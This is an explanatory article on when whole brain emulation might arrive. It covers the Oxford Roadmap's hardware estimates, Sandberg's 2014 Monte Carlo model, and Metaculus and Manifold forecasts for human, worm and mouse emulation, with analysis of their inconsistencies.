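# Forecasting platform predictions of when whole brain emulation will arrive

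## Whole brain emulation, its first estimated dates, and how crowd forecasts work

Whole brain emulation (WBE) is a proposed technology for scanning a brain in enough detail to build a computer model that works as the original did. Nobody has done it for a human. Researchers at Oxford published dates for the necessary hardware in 2008, and one of them published a probability distribution for emulation itself in 2014. The forecasting site Metaculus has collected forecasts from the public since 2016, and the play-money prediction market Manifold began doing so later. These figures differ by decades, partly because forecasters disagree about neuroscience, but a good deal of the difference comes from how they define emulation and what they assume.

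### What counts as an emulation

Whole brain emulation usually means scanning the structure of a particular brain, translating the scan into software, and running the software on suitable hardware, where it should behave in essentially the same way as the original brain. This definition comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that grew out of a May 2007 workshop and is usually called the Roadmap, after its subtitle.

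Taken alone, that last condition would let in a clever imitation, so Sandberg and Bostrom add a distinction from computer science. A simulation reproduces outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causal process behind them. A footnote puts this in symbols. Let a system have a state x(t) that changes by a rule f under inputs I, and let a rule g turn the state into outputs:

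x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own update rule F, simulates the first if the same inputs and nearly the same starting state lead to nearly the same outputs. It emulates the first only if F also matches f, apart from how the states are labelled. A program that had learned to write like someone from their letters could simulate that person without emulating them. The strict version is unworkable for brains, because even three neurons can behave chaotically, and two chaotic systems with slightly different starting points drift apart however good the copy. The authors therefore suggest a softer standard, that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise.

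Some researchers use these terms differently. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) describe an emulation as "a mechanistic simulation at the scale of the whole brain", using "mechanistic" to make the distinction that Sandberg and Bostrom make with "emulation". Anyone reading a forecasting question therefore has to check what the model must reproduce, whether the question's author writes "emulation" or "simulation".

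A connectome, the map of a nervous system's neurons and their connections, is also not enough for emulation, because it shows which cells connect but not how each cell responds to a signal. The standard example is the roundworm *C. elegans*. Biologists published the wiring of its 302 neurons in 1986, but Sandberg and Bostrom noted in 2008 that detailed electrical measurements of those neurons were still missing, probably because the cells are so small. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay for general readers, lists three capabilities that a human emulation would need: recording brain activity, reconstructing the wiring, and using both to build a digital model of the brain.

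### Levels of detail and rungs of success

Sandberg and Bostrom sort the detail an emulation might need into eleven levels, adapting a scheme by the workshop participant John Fiala. Level 1 models only high-level information processing, with no neurons. Level 4 models individual neurons that fire and the synapses between them. Level 5 adds the electrical state of small compartments within each cell (ion channels, currents, voltages), level 6 adds the concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters, and level 7 adds proteins. Level 10 models single molecules, and level 11 models their quantum interactions.

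Whole brain emulation depends on what physicists call scale separation, which means that at some level above the atoms, finer detail stops affecting what happens on the larger scale. Computers have this property, so a programmer can predict what a chip will calculate without following the currents inside it. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if brains lack this property. An informal poll at the workshop put the necessary detail at levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9. The acknowledgements name thirteen participants, so the poll reflects the opinion of a small group, and most of the dates below rely on it.

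The Roadmap also has a ladder of success criteria based on what the finished model can do. The first two rungs cover a list of the brain's parts, a complete scan, and a database that joins the two. The Roadmap counts these as milestones, not emulations. On the third rung, the model produces generic brain-like activity, such as slow-wave sleep. On the fourth, it shows the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species. On the fifth, it must resemble one particular brain more than any other and keep most of that brain's memories and skills. This is the first rung that counts as an upload, meaning an emulation of one individual that keeps what that individual had learned. The three parts of the sixth rung are filling a social role such as an ordinary job, having the same kind of conscious experience as the original, and being the same person. Sandberg and Bostrom mostly leave these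 aside as too hard to test.

The difference between rungs matters a great deal to forecasters. A model that produced convincing slow-wave sleep would reach the third rung, but that would not show whether it had kept any memories.

### The Roadmap's dates are dates for hardware

Sandberg and Bostrom estimate the computing power needed at each level by multiplying the number of things to track by the operations per update and the updates per second. At level 6, for instance, there are 10¹⁸ chemical concentrations, each taking 10³ operations per update and updated 10⁴ times per second, for a total of 10²⁵ operations per second. They then extend two past trends, in which the processing power a dollar bought grew tenfold every 6.4 years on ordinary computers and every 3.7 years on supercomputers. The table shows when, on each trend, one million dollars would buy enough power to emulate a human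 brain in real time.

| Level | Finest thing the model tracks | Operations per second | Year, ordinary computers | Year, supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Firing neurons and synapses | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | Electrical state of cell compartments | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6 | Metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
| 7 | Proteins | 10²⁶ | 2093 | 2048 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2100 | 2052 |
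| 9 | Location of complexes in the cell | 10³⁰ | 2119 | 2063 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

A billion-dollar project could start 19.1 years earlier on the first trend and 11.1 years earlier on the second. Memory is a smaller obstacle, since a million dollars would buy enough to store a level 5 model by 2019. The inputs for level 4 multiply to 10¹⁹, ten times the printed figure, and correcting this would make the level 4 dates roughly four to six years later. The choice of trend has a much larger effect, changing the level 5 date by 35 years.

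Each of these years marks when somebody could afford to run the model if a brain had already been scanned and the scan turned into software, so none of them is a forecast of emulation itself. The authors come closest to a forecast in a "rough conclusion" to the chapter, where they write that if level 5 is enough, human emulations "should be possible before mid-century", with simple mammals one or two decades sooner. They give no probability. Their figures support the mid-century claim if computing follows the supercomputer trend, but on the ordinary trend only a billion-dollar project could afford a human emulation by then, in about 2049. They also say that the tasks specific to emulation, such as handling huge numbers of tissue blocks and reading a synapse's function from its image, are the hardest to forecast, because few people work on them and no large market pays for them.

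### Sandberg's 2014 model

Six years later, *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) gave a probability distribution for when emulation itself would arrive. A Monte Carlo model picks a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the result, and repeats this many times to show how often each result occurs. Sandberg set four conditions for emulation: enough computing power to run a sufficiently detailed model, a project that can afford that computing power, a scanner that can capture at least one human brain at the same resolution, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a running model.

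The hardware date is the first year in which the budget buys enough computing power for the emulation. Each run draws a level of detail from a bell curve centred near level 5, with a spread of about one level, and converts it into a computing requirement. It then draws a budget between one million and one billion dollars, with every tenfold step equally likely. Finally, it projects computing power per dollar by resampling historical data on computer performance and fitting an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and eventually flattens. In some runs the curve flattens before the budget can buy enough computing power, so there is no hardware date.

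The other two dates both count from the start of serious work on scanning and interpreting brains, which Sandberg assumed would come at some time in the following 30 years. He drew the time needed for scanning from a bell curve with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 10, and turned any negative draw positive. For the neuroscience he used a standard deviation of 30 years. He considered this the hardest part to estimate, since progress depends on funding, luck and whether the chosen methods suit the problem, and nobody will know which past projects it resembles until the work is well advanced.

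Emulation arrives when the last piece does:

T(emulation) = max[T(hardware), T(scanning), T(neuroscience)]

In an example with invented but typical numbers, one run draws level 5 and a budget of $100 million. Level 5 requires 10²² operations per second, so each dollar must buy 10¹⁴, which computers in this run achieve in 2058. Research starts in 2027. Scanning takes 13 years, until 2040, and the neuroscience takes 22, until 2049. The run records 2058, when the last of the three is ready, so having the scanner ten years earlier would not change the date. If the neuroscience took 44 years instead, the run would record 2071, and computers would have been improving for 13 years beyond what one emulation needs. If they became a thousand times cheaper in that time, the same budget would run a thousand emulations on the first day. Sandberg calls this surplus computing power "overshoot".

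Taking the latest date also makes the estimate later than any single condition suggests. If three independent conditions each had a 50% chance of being met by 2050, the chance of all three being met by then would be one in eight. The effect is weaker in Sandberg's model, where scanning and neuroscience start together, but it still makes the estimate later.

Sandberg obtained a median date of 2064 from 100,000 runs, with a quarter of the successful runs finishing before 2053 and a quarter after 2080. Only 2.4% finished before 2040. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Which requirement is met last affects how much warning the world would get. If it is hardware, emulations of smaller animals should appear well before a human one, whereas a breakthrough in neuroscience could come suddenly after a long period of little apparent progress.

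The median date assumes that emulation eventually arrives, a condition people tend to omit when they quote it. In 20% of the runs, computers never became good enough. With those runs included, the median falls somewhere between 2064 and 2080, when 62.5% of the successful runs, or half of all runs, have produced an emulation. Sandberg warns against treating the 20% as a serious estimate, and he leaves out the possibility that brains are not computable or that no scan can capture what matters.

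The result is also more sensitive to the choice of data and curve than its quartiles suggest. With an older set of data on computer performance, compiled by the economist William Nordhaus, the median moves to 2059 and 51% of runs never succeed. With a plain exponential curve in place of the S-shaped one, the median moves to 2115, because that curve follows the slower long-run trend and misses the speed-up after 2000. The medians span 56 years, about twice the 27 years between the quartiles of the main result. Sandberg advised readers to take the predictions "with a great deal of salt" because the inputs were largely his own guesses, though the model is useful for showing how different guesses change the date.

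*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and human researchers checked and revised, mistakenly credits the estimate of 50% by 2064 to the 2008 Roadmap. The estimate comes from the 2014 model, where Sandberg reports it as the output of his own runs, and it depends on hardware data that he adopted only in version 1.2 of the paper. The Roadmap's forecasting passages and computing tables contain no such median. Their nearest figure is 2063, the year in which a supercomputer able to run a level 9 model would cost a million dollars. The mistake is understandable, since the 2014 model takes its levels and computing demands from the Roadmap and the two share an author. However, it makes one researcher's guesses look like the finding of an expert workshop.

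### Other early assessments

Eth, Foust and Whale (2014) asked in *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* whether emulation was plausible by 2063. They thought the outcome depended mainly on whether engineers could build tiny probes that record from neurons inside a living brain, and whether the culture around the technology became cooperative or competitive. They built four scenarios from these two factors and judged the most likely to be one in which emulation is achieved and serves moderately cooperative ends. This sounds more optimistic than Sandberg's median, but the two are hard to compare because the most likely of four scenarios can still have a probability well below one half.

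In Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the organisers wrote that they knew of no comprehensive evaluation since the Roadmap. At the meeting, Robert McIntyre, of the brain-preservation company Nectome, discussed the potential for uploading a human brain within five years, while Sandberg described advances since 2008 as gradual but significant. The 175-page *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* is a later technical review covering five species, from worm to human, and a group at the Carboncopies foundation is working on a revised Roadmap. For most of the time that the public has been forecasting emulation online, though, the main published estimates were those in the documents from 2008 and 2014.

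### How a platform makes one forecast out of many

On a date question, Metaculus asks each user for a probability distribution over a range of dates rather than a single year. The user shapes a bell curve and can add up to four more, for example to express a belief that emulation will come either soon or very late. Metaculus says it bases the community prediction on the median of users' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. Outliers have little effect on a median, so a user who moves from 2100 to 2500 barely changes it.

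The community prediction can also shift when nobody has changed their mind. In an example on the site's help page, three users forecast 80%, 60% and 20% on a yes-or-no question, which makes the community prediction 60%. When the user at 60% withdraws, it drops to 50%. The site now withdraws forecasts automatically, by default after 10% of a question's lifetime, unless the user renews them. This removes stale forecasts quickly from a month-long question, but a forecast on an 80-year question can stand for eight years without an update.

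Most discussions summarize the combined distribution by its median and interquartile range. The median is the date by which the forecast gives a 50% chance that the event has happened. The interquartile range runs from the 25% date to the 75% date, so the forecast gives an even chance that the true date falls outside it.

Many questions have an open upper bound, which lets users put probability on "later than the last date shown". When a question asks when something will first occur, that option covers both "much later" and "never", so a median date from such a question allows for the chance that emulation never comes, which Sandberg's 2064 does not. If more than a quarter of the probability lies beyond the bound, the 75% date has no definite value, and if more than half does, neither does the median. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* says that the site collects no detail past the bound and scores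 an outcome there like a yes-or-no question, using only the total probability placed there. Users therefore have no reason to think about how that probability is spread over later dates.

A play-money market such as Manifold sets its probability through trading. A share might pay one unit of site currency if a human emulation exists by 2050 and nothing otherwise, so a price of 0.30 means a probability of 30%. A trader who believes the chance is 40% expects to gain 0.10 on each share and buys, which pushes the price up until buyers and sellers balance. Traders with more currency move the price further, whereas Metaculus gives users' forecasts of the same age equal weight. This kind of market also gives a probability for only one deadline, so it is comparable to Metaculus's cumulative probability at that deadline, not its median date. Distant deadlines weaken the incentive to correct prices,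 because a trader who spots a wrong price in 2026 may have to wait until 2050 for the payout and can usually find a quicker use for the currency.

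## Forecasts of the first human emulation, 2016 to 2026

### Emulation as the first route to human-level AI

Metaculus opened question 372, *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route*, on 6 November 2016. The question is whether a working emulation of a human will arrive before any other kind of human-level digital intelligence, not when it will arrive. The background text refers to *The Age of Em*, in which the economist Robin Hanson describes a society where emulations came first.

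Hanson had earlier taken the emulation side in an even-odds bet with Joshua Fox. The loser owes whatever $3,000 in stock-market funds has grown into by the time non-biological minds of at least human level control more computing power than ordinary humans do. Hanson reasoned that complex, finely adapted systems such as cities, languages and legal codes are very hard to rebuild from scratch. So he expected anyone who could copy a human mind in detail to have a large advantage over anyone who had to reinvent it. Machine learning has since weakened this argument, because developers can now train capable systems without copying a brain.

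The full criteria appear under the question's short title, *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI*. The question resolves yes if someone creates a "viable (functioning, lasting, sane, etc.)" emulated human, by directly simulating the connectome and as much physical detail as that needs, before any other digital entity equals or surpasses people at most or all core cognitive abilities. The emulation does not have to keep a particular person's memories, so a generic human mind would qualify, which is roughly the fourth level on the Roadmap's scale.

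The question originally resolved no if neither technology had appeared by 1 January 2060. On 20 October 2018 an edit changed that outcome to "ambiguous", which turned the forecast into a conditional probability:

before the edit: P(emulation comes first, by 2060)

after the edit: P(emulation comes first, by 2060) / P(either arrives by 2060)

A forecaster who saw a 2% chance of emulation arriving by 2060 and before human-level AI, and a 50% chance of either technology arriving by then, should have answered 2% before the edit and 4% after it. The difference is small today, since most Metaculus users expect human-level AI long before 2060. Neither answer is a forecast of when emulation will arrive, because an emulation built a month after the first human-level AI would count as a no.

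With 429 forecasters, the community prediction stood at 1.5%. It was 1.3% in early October 2025 and 1% later that month, with 434 forecasters and the question still open. Forecasters have given similarly low odds on other questions about whether emulation will come first. Hanson made another bet that it would, with the AI researcher Matthew Barnett. In autumn 2024, 71 forecasters on Barnett's Metaculus question, *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, gave Hanson a 3% chance. A third question, on whether mind uploading will happen before AGI, stood at 1% in November 2025 and 0.5% in Metaculus's October 2026 listing.

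### The date of the first full emulation

The main question about timing is Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?*, question 2813. It opened on 29 June 2019, closes at the end of 2100 and is scheduled to resolve on 1 January 2300. Archived copies omit the resolution criteria. This is a serious gap because "emulated in full" could describe a generic brain model that runs for a few seconds or a lasting copy of one person, and the two could arrive decades apart.

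The table gives the dated figures for this question and four related ones.

| Metaculus question | Date of figure | Median or probability | Quartiles | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of first full human emulation | Autumn 2025 | March 2073 | December 2041 to 2204 | 173 |
| | October 2025 | November 2073 | January 2042 to 2207 | 173 |
| Cost of one subjective hour | July 2025 | $7,223 | $110 to $368,000 | 41 |
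| | October 2025 | $7,620 | $138 to $381,000 | 41 |
| | June 2026 | $5,306 | $90 to $236,000 | 41 |
| Most people uploaded in any five years | October 2025 | 93,700 | 649 to 17 million | 52 |
| Uploading before AGI | November 2025 | 1% | | 89 |
| | October 2026 | 0.5% | | 92 |
| Uploading within five years after AGI | December 2024 | 1.5% | 0.1% to 30% | 49 |
| | November 2025 | 1% | | 76 |
| | October 2026 | 4.5% | | 85 |

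Both medians for the first emulation come from the same few months, so they cannot show whether the forecast has changed since 2019. They fall within the range of 2064 to 2080 that Sandberg's 2014 model implies when its failed runs are included. The forecasts' quartiles are about 165 years apart, much wider than the 27 years between Sandberg's.

The distribution is also oddly shaped. The probability per year is highest before 2042, yet a quarter of the total falls after 2207, including never. Spreading each quarter of the probability evenly over its years gives about 1.5 percentage points a year from late 2025 to 2042, 0.8 points a year from then to 2073, and 0.2 points a year from 2073 to 2207. A split among users would produce this shape, and some may expect advanced AI to solve the problem quickly while others think it extremely hard or impossible. If so, few users expect the first emulation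 around the median date of 2073.

### Cost and numbers

Two companion questions from the same summer are about what the first emulations would be like. Metaculus' *If and when the first whole human brain is successfully emulated* (2019) asks how much it would cost to run the emulation for an hour as the emulated person would experience it. The median forecast has stayed between about $5,000 and $8,000. In July 2025 forecasters gave an 8.8% chance that the cost would exceed $1 billion an hour.

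The 2026 essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that one emulation would need about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, mainly to hold the state of its synapses in memory. At $2 per chip-hour, that is $40,000 per hour of real time. The emulation might run at up to five times human speed, so a subjective hour would cost between $8,000 and $40,000. The Metaculus median is a little below that range.

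However, the essay uses today's prices, and the median date is 2073. On the slower of the Roadmap's two hardware trends, computing would become roughly 20 million times cheaper by then, reducing $40,000 to less than a cent. A cost in the thousands makes more sense if forecasters expect hardware to be the last obstacle, because then somebody would run the first emulation as soon as a large budget could cover it, whatever the year. They may also expect emulation to need far more detail than the essay assumes, or they may never have compared their answers to the two questions.

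The other companion question, Metaculus' *If a whole human brain is successfully emulated by 2100* (2019), is about the largest number of humans uploaded in any five-year period. Its median was about 177,000 when it had 51 forecasters and 93,700 in October 2025, when it had 52. The fall in the median means little because the forecasts vary so widely. The lower quartile is about the size of a small clinical trial, and the upper quartile, some 26,000 times as large, is about the population of a mid-sized country.

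### Checking the dates against the AGI forecasts

In July 2024 Will Aldred, then at Metaculus, posted *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* (2024). It is part of Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024), a series of 33 questions, most of which assume AGI does not cause human extinction. The forecast on the date question can be checked against this one combined with the site's forecast for AGI.

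In October 2026 Metaculus's median date for the first general AI system was 8 November 2030, with quartiles of March 2028 and October 2036. The uploading question gives a 4.5% chance that uploading has happened by five years after AGI, which is November 2035 if AGI arrives on the median date. The date question gives a 25% chance of uploading before January 2042. If that 25% is spread evenly from late 2025, about 16% falls before November 2035. An even spread is probably wrong, since it puts nearly 8% before AGI, and the questions about which comes first put that chance at about 1%. If the whole 25% is spread over the years after November 2030 instead, about 11% still falls before November 2035, more than twice the 4.5%.

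The forecasts are even less consistent when the figures compared were recorded closer together. The date forecast is from autumn 2025, when the uploading question stood at 1%. The AGI median recorded closest to then is August 2032, from a Metaculus page that the Longterm Wiki cached in March 2026. The even spread gives about 18% by August 2037, five years after that median.

These forecasts do not strictly contradict each other, because uploading could arrive more than five years after AGI and still before 2042. AGI has a 75% chance of arriving by October 2036, its upper quartile, in which case the five years end before 2042. The 20.5-point difference between the forecasts (25 minus 4.5) must come entirely from those cases, with uploading arriving after the five years but before January 2042. The chance of this happening in those cases is therefore about 27%, over about six years if AGI arrives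 on its median date. To hold both forecasts, forecasters would have to believe that uploading has a chance of under 1% a year in the first five years after AGI and then becomes about five times as likely per year.

It is hard to see why the probability for the first five years after AGI is so low. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* is sceptical about emulation in general, yet it estimates a minimum delay after AGI of only about a year. It allows 3 to 12 months to learn the rules by which neurons change, 2 to 4 months to test the method on a mouse, and 2 to 4 months to scan a human, mostly one after another. These figures are optimistic and many things could go wrong, but if the physical work takes one to three years, the first five years should get a good share of the probability. Low demand would be a better reason for a low figure. The essay estimates that the equipment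 for a fast scan would cost on the order of $10 billion. The scan would destroy the brain, and the emulation would do the same work as an AI at a far higher price. Perhaps nobody would bother for a while, but that would also lower the probability for 2042.

Wording could explain part of the gap. If the date question accepts a generic brain model and the uploading question requires a particular person, then 11% to 16% for the first and 4.5% for the second would mean that uploads follow by 2035 in between a quarter and two-fifths of the cases where emulation succeeds, which is believable. The explanation is less believable for the 1% of November 2025, because uploads would then follow in only about one case in 18. The question about numbers also counts against it, since it uses "emulated" and then "uploaded" in the same sentence, which suggests that its author thought of them as the same event.

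Having different forecasters probably matters at least as much. In December 2024, Metaculus reported a median of 1.5% on the uploading question, with forecasts ranging from 0.1% to 30%. When forecasts vary this much, a few people near the middle can move the median a long way. The median more than quadrupled between November 2025 and October 2026, while the number of forecasters rose by nine. The assumption about extinction explains almost nothing. Metaculus users give only a 1% chance that humans are extinct five years after AGI, and excluding those cases should make uploading slightly more likely, not less.

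Anyone who accepts the site's AGI dates and its low probability of uploading soon after AGI should probably put the chance of a true upload before 2042 below 25%.

### Prices on Manifold

Manifold has several markets on human uploading, each with different rules. Barnett wrote the most detailed one, on whether a successful human brain uploading technology will be developed before 2040. To resolve yes, the market requires a scan that captures at least 90% of the brain's neurons, synapses and glial (supporting) cells, along with relevant molecular details. The upload must describe at least ten memories that independent sources can verify, satisfy a panel of three experts that its personality matches the original person's, and score within 5% of that person on cognitive and behavioural tests. Two outside organisations must confirm the result. Traders put the chance at 10%.

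A market with looser evidence rules gives a much higher probability for the same deadline. Manifold's *Before what year will a human brain (mind) be successfully uploaded* accepts a formal statement from a peer-reviewed journal or a reputable institution that somebody's memories, personality, consciousness and sense of self now run on a computer. Traders put 34% on an upload before 2040 and 52% on one before 2050, so the median is about 25 years earlier than on Metaculus. They put only 11% on "never", which in this market also covers any date from 2100 onward. Metaculus users put at least 25% on the same outcomes.

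The wording surely explains some of the difference between 10% and 34%, since a lab could publish a claim without passing Barnett's tests. But the looser market also requires consciousness, which Barnett's does not, and different people set the two prices. Both markets were so small that one determined new user could have set either price. Barnett's had ten traders and the other had six, who had traded about 305 units of site currency in total, less than a third of the 1,000 that Manifold gives each new account.

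In two other markets, traders seem to have ignored the rules altogether. Manifold's *Human whole brain emulation before 2100?* resolves yes only if more than 75% of philosophers of mind agree that an emulation preserved the person's identity. One commenter objected that philosophers of mind cannot even agree that dualism is false. Agreement on that scale seems much less likely than emulation itself, yet the market stood at 80%. The title of *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?* describes a conditional probability, but its rules require both that someone uploads a brain and that no other human-level AI exists yet. Anyone who expected AGI around 2030 should have given that combination a probability close to zero. Seven traders had it at 38%, while a commenter who had published on emulation calculated a probability of about 2.5%.

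Prices also conflict in another series of questions, which requires ten expert signatories as well as a formal publication. In mid-2025 a Manifold listing showed an 82% chance of an upload before 2075 and a 75% chance of one before 2100. The second probability cannot be lower, because any upload before 2075 is also before 2100. A trader could have bought "yes" for 2100 at 0.75 and "no" for 2075 at 0.18, paying 0.93 for a pair of shares certain to return at least 1. The riskless gain would be about 7.5%, or 0.15% a year if the trader had to wait until 2075. The price for 2075 fell to 65% in December 2025 and had risen to 74% by February 2026, with 15 traders.

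### Incentives and track record

Long waits also bias prices, probably upward. A "yes" share in the 2075 market pays out as soon as somebody achieves an upload, but a "no" share pays nothing until 2075, so traders who dislike waiting will prefer "yes" at the same odds. One trader commented on a Manifold market about animal brains that "long term markets don't work" and that many of the site's users were deluded about the distant future.

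Metaculus users do not stake any currency, but their rewards have a similar bias. A user who cared only about points would put all their probability on years they might live to see, because they could not collect points for correctly predicting emulation in 2150. That would raise the early part of the distribution, which looks too high in the comparison with AGI. There is no evidence that users do this deliberately, and many forecast out of interest, but the scoring gives them little reason to think carefully about the 22nd century.

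Some of the 173 forecasts may also be out of date, made before most of the recent progress in AI. The date question runs for more than 81 years, so under the site's default rule, a forecast made the day the question opened can stay in the community prediction, at reduced weight, until August 2027.

Nobody yet knows how accurate Metaculus is over such periods. Its question on emulation as the first route is only ten years old, and none of the questions in the table has resolved, so users can cite only its good results on questions that close within months or a few years. Aldred made this distinction when announcing the AGI series in *'Five Years After AGI' Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*. Aldred advised readers to simply defer to the community prediction on short-term geopolitics, but to examine forecasters' reasoning first on some long-term questions, where the community has less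 of a track record.

The AGI forecasts are the nearest thing to a test. In the same Manifold comments, the user Oleg Eterevsky recalled that the median on a 2020 Metaculus question about "weak" AGI, a less demanding standard, was at first later than 2050 and at one point passed 2100. By October 2026, the median was September 2027. That question has not resolved either, but at least one of those medians must be wrong by more than twenty years.

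## Forecasts of worm, fly and mouse emulation, 2011 to 2026

### Why the worm became the test case

Forecasts of animal emulation are easier to check than forecasts of human emulation because several have already passed their deadlines. Most are about the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose 302 neurons make up the simplest brain that researchers can readily study. Computers have been able to run a model of that size since at least 1986, when the worm's wiring was published. Of the requirements in Sandberg's 2014 model, the hardware and a basic scan have been available for decades, and the remaining one is the neuroscience.

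The wiring turned out to be too little to go on. Jeff Kaufman (2014), in *We Haven't Uploaded Worms*, explained why with a simple model neuron that fires when the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. In symbols, neuron j fires if

Σ w(i,j) × x(i) > θ(j)

where x(i) is the activity of input neuron i, w(i,j) is the strength of its connection to neuron j (negative if it inhibits), and θ(j) is the threshold. The worm's connectome gives neither the strengths nor the thresholds. In 2011 researchers did not know even the sign of many of the worm's synapses. Worms also learn, for instance that a certain temperature means food. Kaufman reasoned that they must do this by changing the strengths, since they grow no new neurons or connections, so a model also needs the rule for those changes.

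Modellers guessed the missing connection strengths. Around 2004, a team at Hiroshima University used machine learning to find strengths that made a simulated worm back away from a poke on the head. Many sets of strengths could presumably produce this response, and there was no evidence that the team had found those of a real worm. A 2025 essay in Asterisk also points out that the 1986 map combined five animals, so it didn't match any single worm.

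In Kaufman's *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes* (2011), Ken Hayworth, who works on brain scanning, suggested that a well-studied piece of mammal brain such as the retina might be easier to emulate than the worm, since researchers already had good models of it. Stephen Larson, who coordinated the open-source worm project OpenWorm, replied that nobody had a retina connectome and that experts still argued about its cell types. The Asterisk essay, whose author is building a worm simulation, gives another reason to start with small animals. Microscopes can record activity through only about 750 microns of living tissue, so whole-brain recording is limited to animals such as worms, flies and larval zebrafish.

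### The predictions of 2011

David Dalrymple, then at MIT, planned to get the missing numbers from living worms. He would use light to activate individual neurons, record how the others responded, and repeat this thousands of times, with a statistical program choosing each test. In a 2011 LessWrong discussion, he expected to finish in two to three years and said he would be extremely surprised if the problem was still open in 2020. When another user asked for predictions to register, he gave a 76% chance that a complete functional simulation of the worm's nervous system would exist on 8 June 2014, and a 99.8% chance that one would exist on 1 January 2020.

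Neither prediction came true. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Dalrymple's predictions score 0.58 and 0.996, where 1 is the worst possible score and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. In the second prediction, Dalrymple allowed a 0.2% chance of failure, made up of 0.04% for a disaster that disrupted neuroscience and 0.16% for the problem being hard enough to take eight years. One commenter objected that many readers would give a civilisation-wide disruption alone more than 0.2%. Another argued that new doctoral students are usually far too optimistic about their research and gave a 90% chance that there would be no worm emulation by 2015, a prediction that scores 0.01.

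Dalrymple left the project in 2012, so the predictions are a poor measure of how hard the problem is. *No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years* (2021), a review on LessWrong, quotes him as saying that with $1 million in seed money he would not have had to cancel the project. Still, a good forecast would have allowed for how easily a small project can end when its money runs out or its founder leaves.

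Kaufman was more cautious than Dalrymple but also too early. In 2011 he expected a worm simulation in about ten years, and he used that to estimate a date for humans. People had already worked on the worm for at least 15 years, so success would take 25 in total. He guessed that a human would need 100 times as much discovery and innovation, and that early successes would attract ten times the effort:

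(100 / 10) × (15 + 10) = 250 years

Neither factor had data behind it, and Kaufman acknowledged huge uncertainties. A LessWrong commenter gave the Human Genome Project as a counterexample, since most of the work there went into developing methods and the early pace was a bad guide to later progress. Kaufman later accepted that worm emulation was far behind his 2021 date. When asked about the prospect of emulated worms, he replied that human emulation would still be at least 58 years away. He added that if uploading a worm took more than 40 years from the first attempts, he would expect human emulation later than he had before.

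### A test for an uploaded worm

Dalrymple had not wanted to write a formal judging procedure, because he would know whether a result satisfied him. In a 2014 post, Kaufman proposed an experiment that outsiders could judge. Researchers would train two groups of worms to respond differently to the same stimulus, scan both groups, build models from the scans, and present the stimulus to the models. Each model should respond as its own worm did. Kaufman also wanted evidence that the models could learn as worms do.

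The test needs two groups because a generic worm model, which responds the same way whichever worm it represents, can match only one of them. The test therefore detects an upload without anyone having to judge whether a simulated worm moves naturally. The training is also feasible. In the comments on the 2021 review, a reader cited an experiment in which worms that had learned to react to a smell still remembered it after researchers froze and revived them.

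A Manifold market on uploading a trained animal has nearly the same rules. Someone must train an individual animal to behave differently from its peers, scan its brain, and simulate the scan. The simulation must show the learned behaviour. Any trainable animal is eligible, and the result must appear in a peer-reviewed journal or whatever has replaced them. The rules require only one trained animal, and the simulation need not learn anything new. If the behaviour is a simple choice between left and right, a generic model could pass by luck, so a careful experimenter would also simulate untrained animals.

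### Metaculus forecasts for the worm

Metaculus has two main questions about the worm. *Before 2030, will C. elegans be uploaded* (2020) requires an upload to "the satisfaction of top computational neuroscientists". *When will a digital model of the C. elegans nervous system* concerns the date when a model reproduces the worm's full behavioural repertoire with at least 90% accuracy. The table gives the dated figures for these and two related questions.

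| Metaculus question | Date of figure | Forecast | Quartiles | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm uploaded before 2030 | October 2024 | 30% | | 112 |
| | February 2025 | 30% | 23% to 40% | 112 |
| | October 2025 | 33% | | 115 |
| Worm model with 90% accuracy | October 2025 | 2059 to 2063 | 2044 to after 2075 | 10 |
| | August 2026 | 2050 | | 14 |
| Model predicts every worm neuron before 2031, if funded | December 2023 | 25% | 20% to 33% | 16 |
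| Exascale connectome by June 2031 | October 2025 | 58% | | 27 |

Going by their titles, the two main forecasts are hard to reconcile. In October 2025 forecasters gave a 25% chance that a model would reach 90% accuracy before 2044, which implies about a 6% chance before 2030 if the probability is spread evenly over the years. In the same month forecasters gave a 33% chance of an upload before 2030, more than five times as high, even though an upload should be harder because it must also keep what one particular worm had learned.

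Both forecasts could be right if top neuroscientists would accept much less than 90% of the full repertoire. Even if the whole 25% probability fell before 2030, 8 of the 33 percentage points would have to come from cases where the experts are satisfied by 2030 but no model reaches 90% until at least 2044. If the 25% is spread evenly over the years, more than four-fifths of the 33 points would have to come from cases where the experts are satisfied before any model meets the 90% standard. This is possible, because experts might accept a model that predicts neural activity well but omits some rare behaviours, while a single behaviour that is hard to model could delay the other question's resolution for years. The titles are also ambiguous, since "top" could mean three people or thirty, and 90% accuracy could mean nine behaviours out of ten or a 90% match on each.

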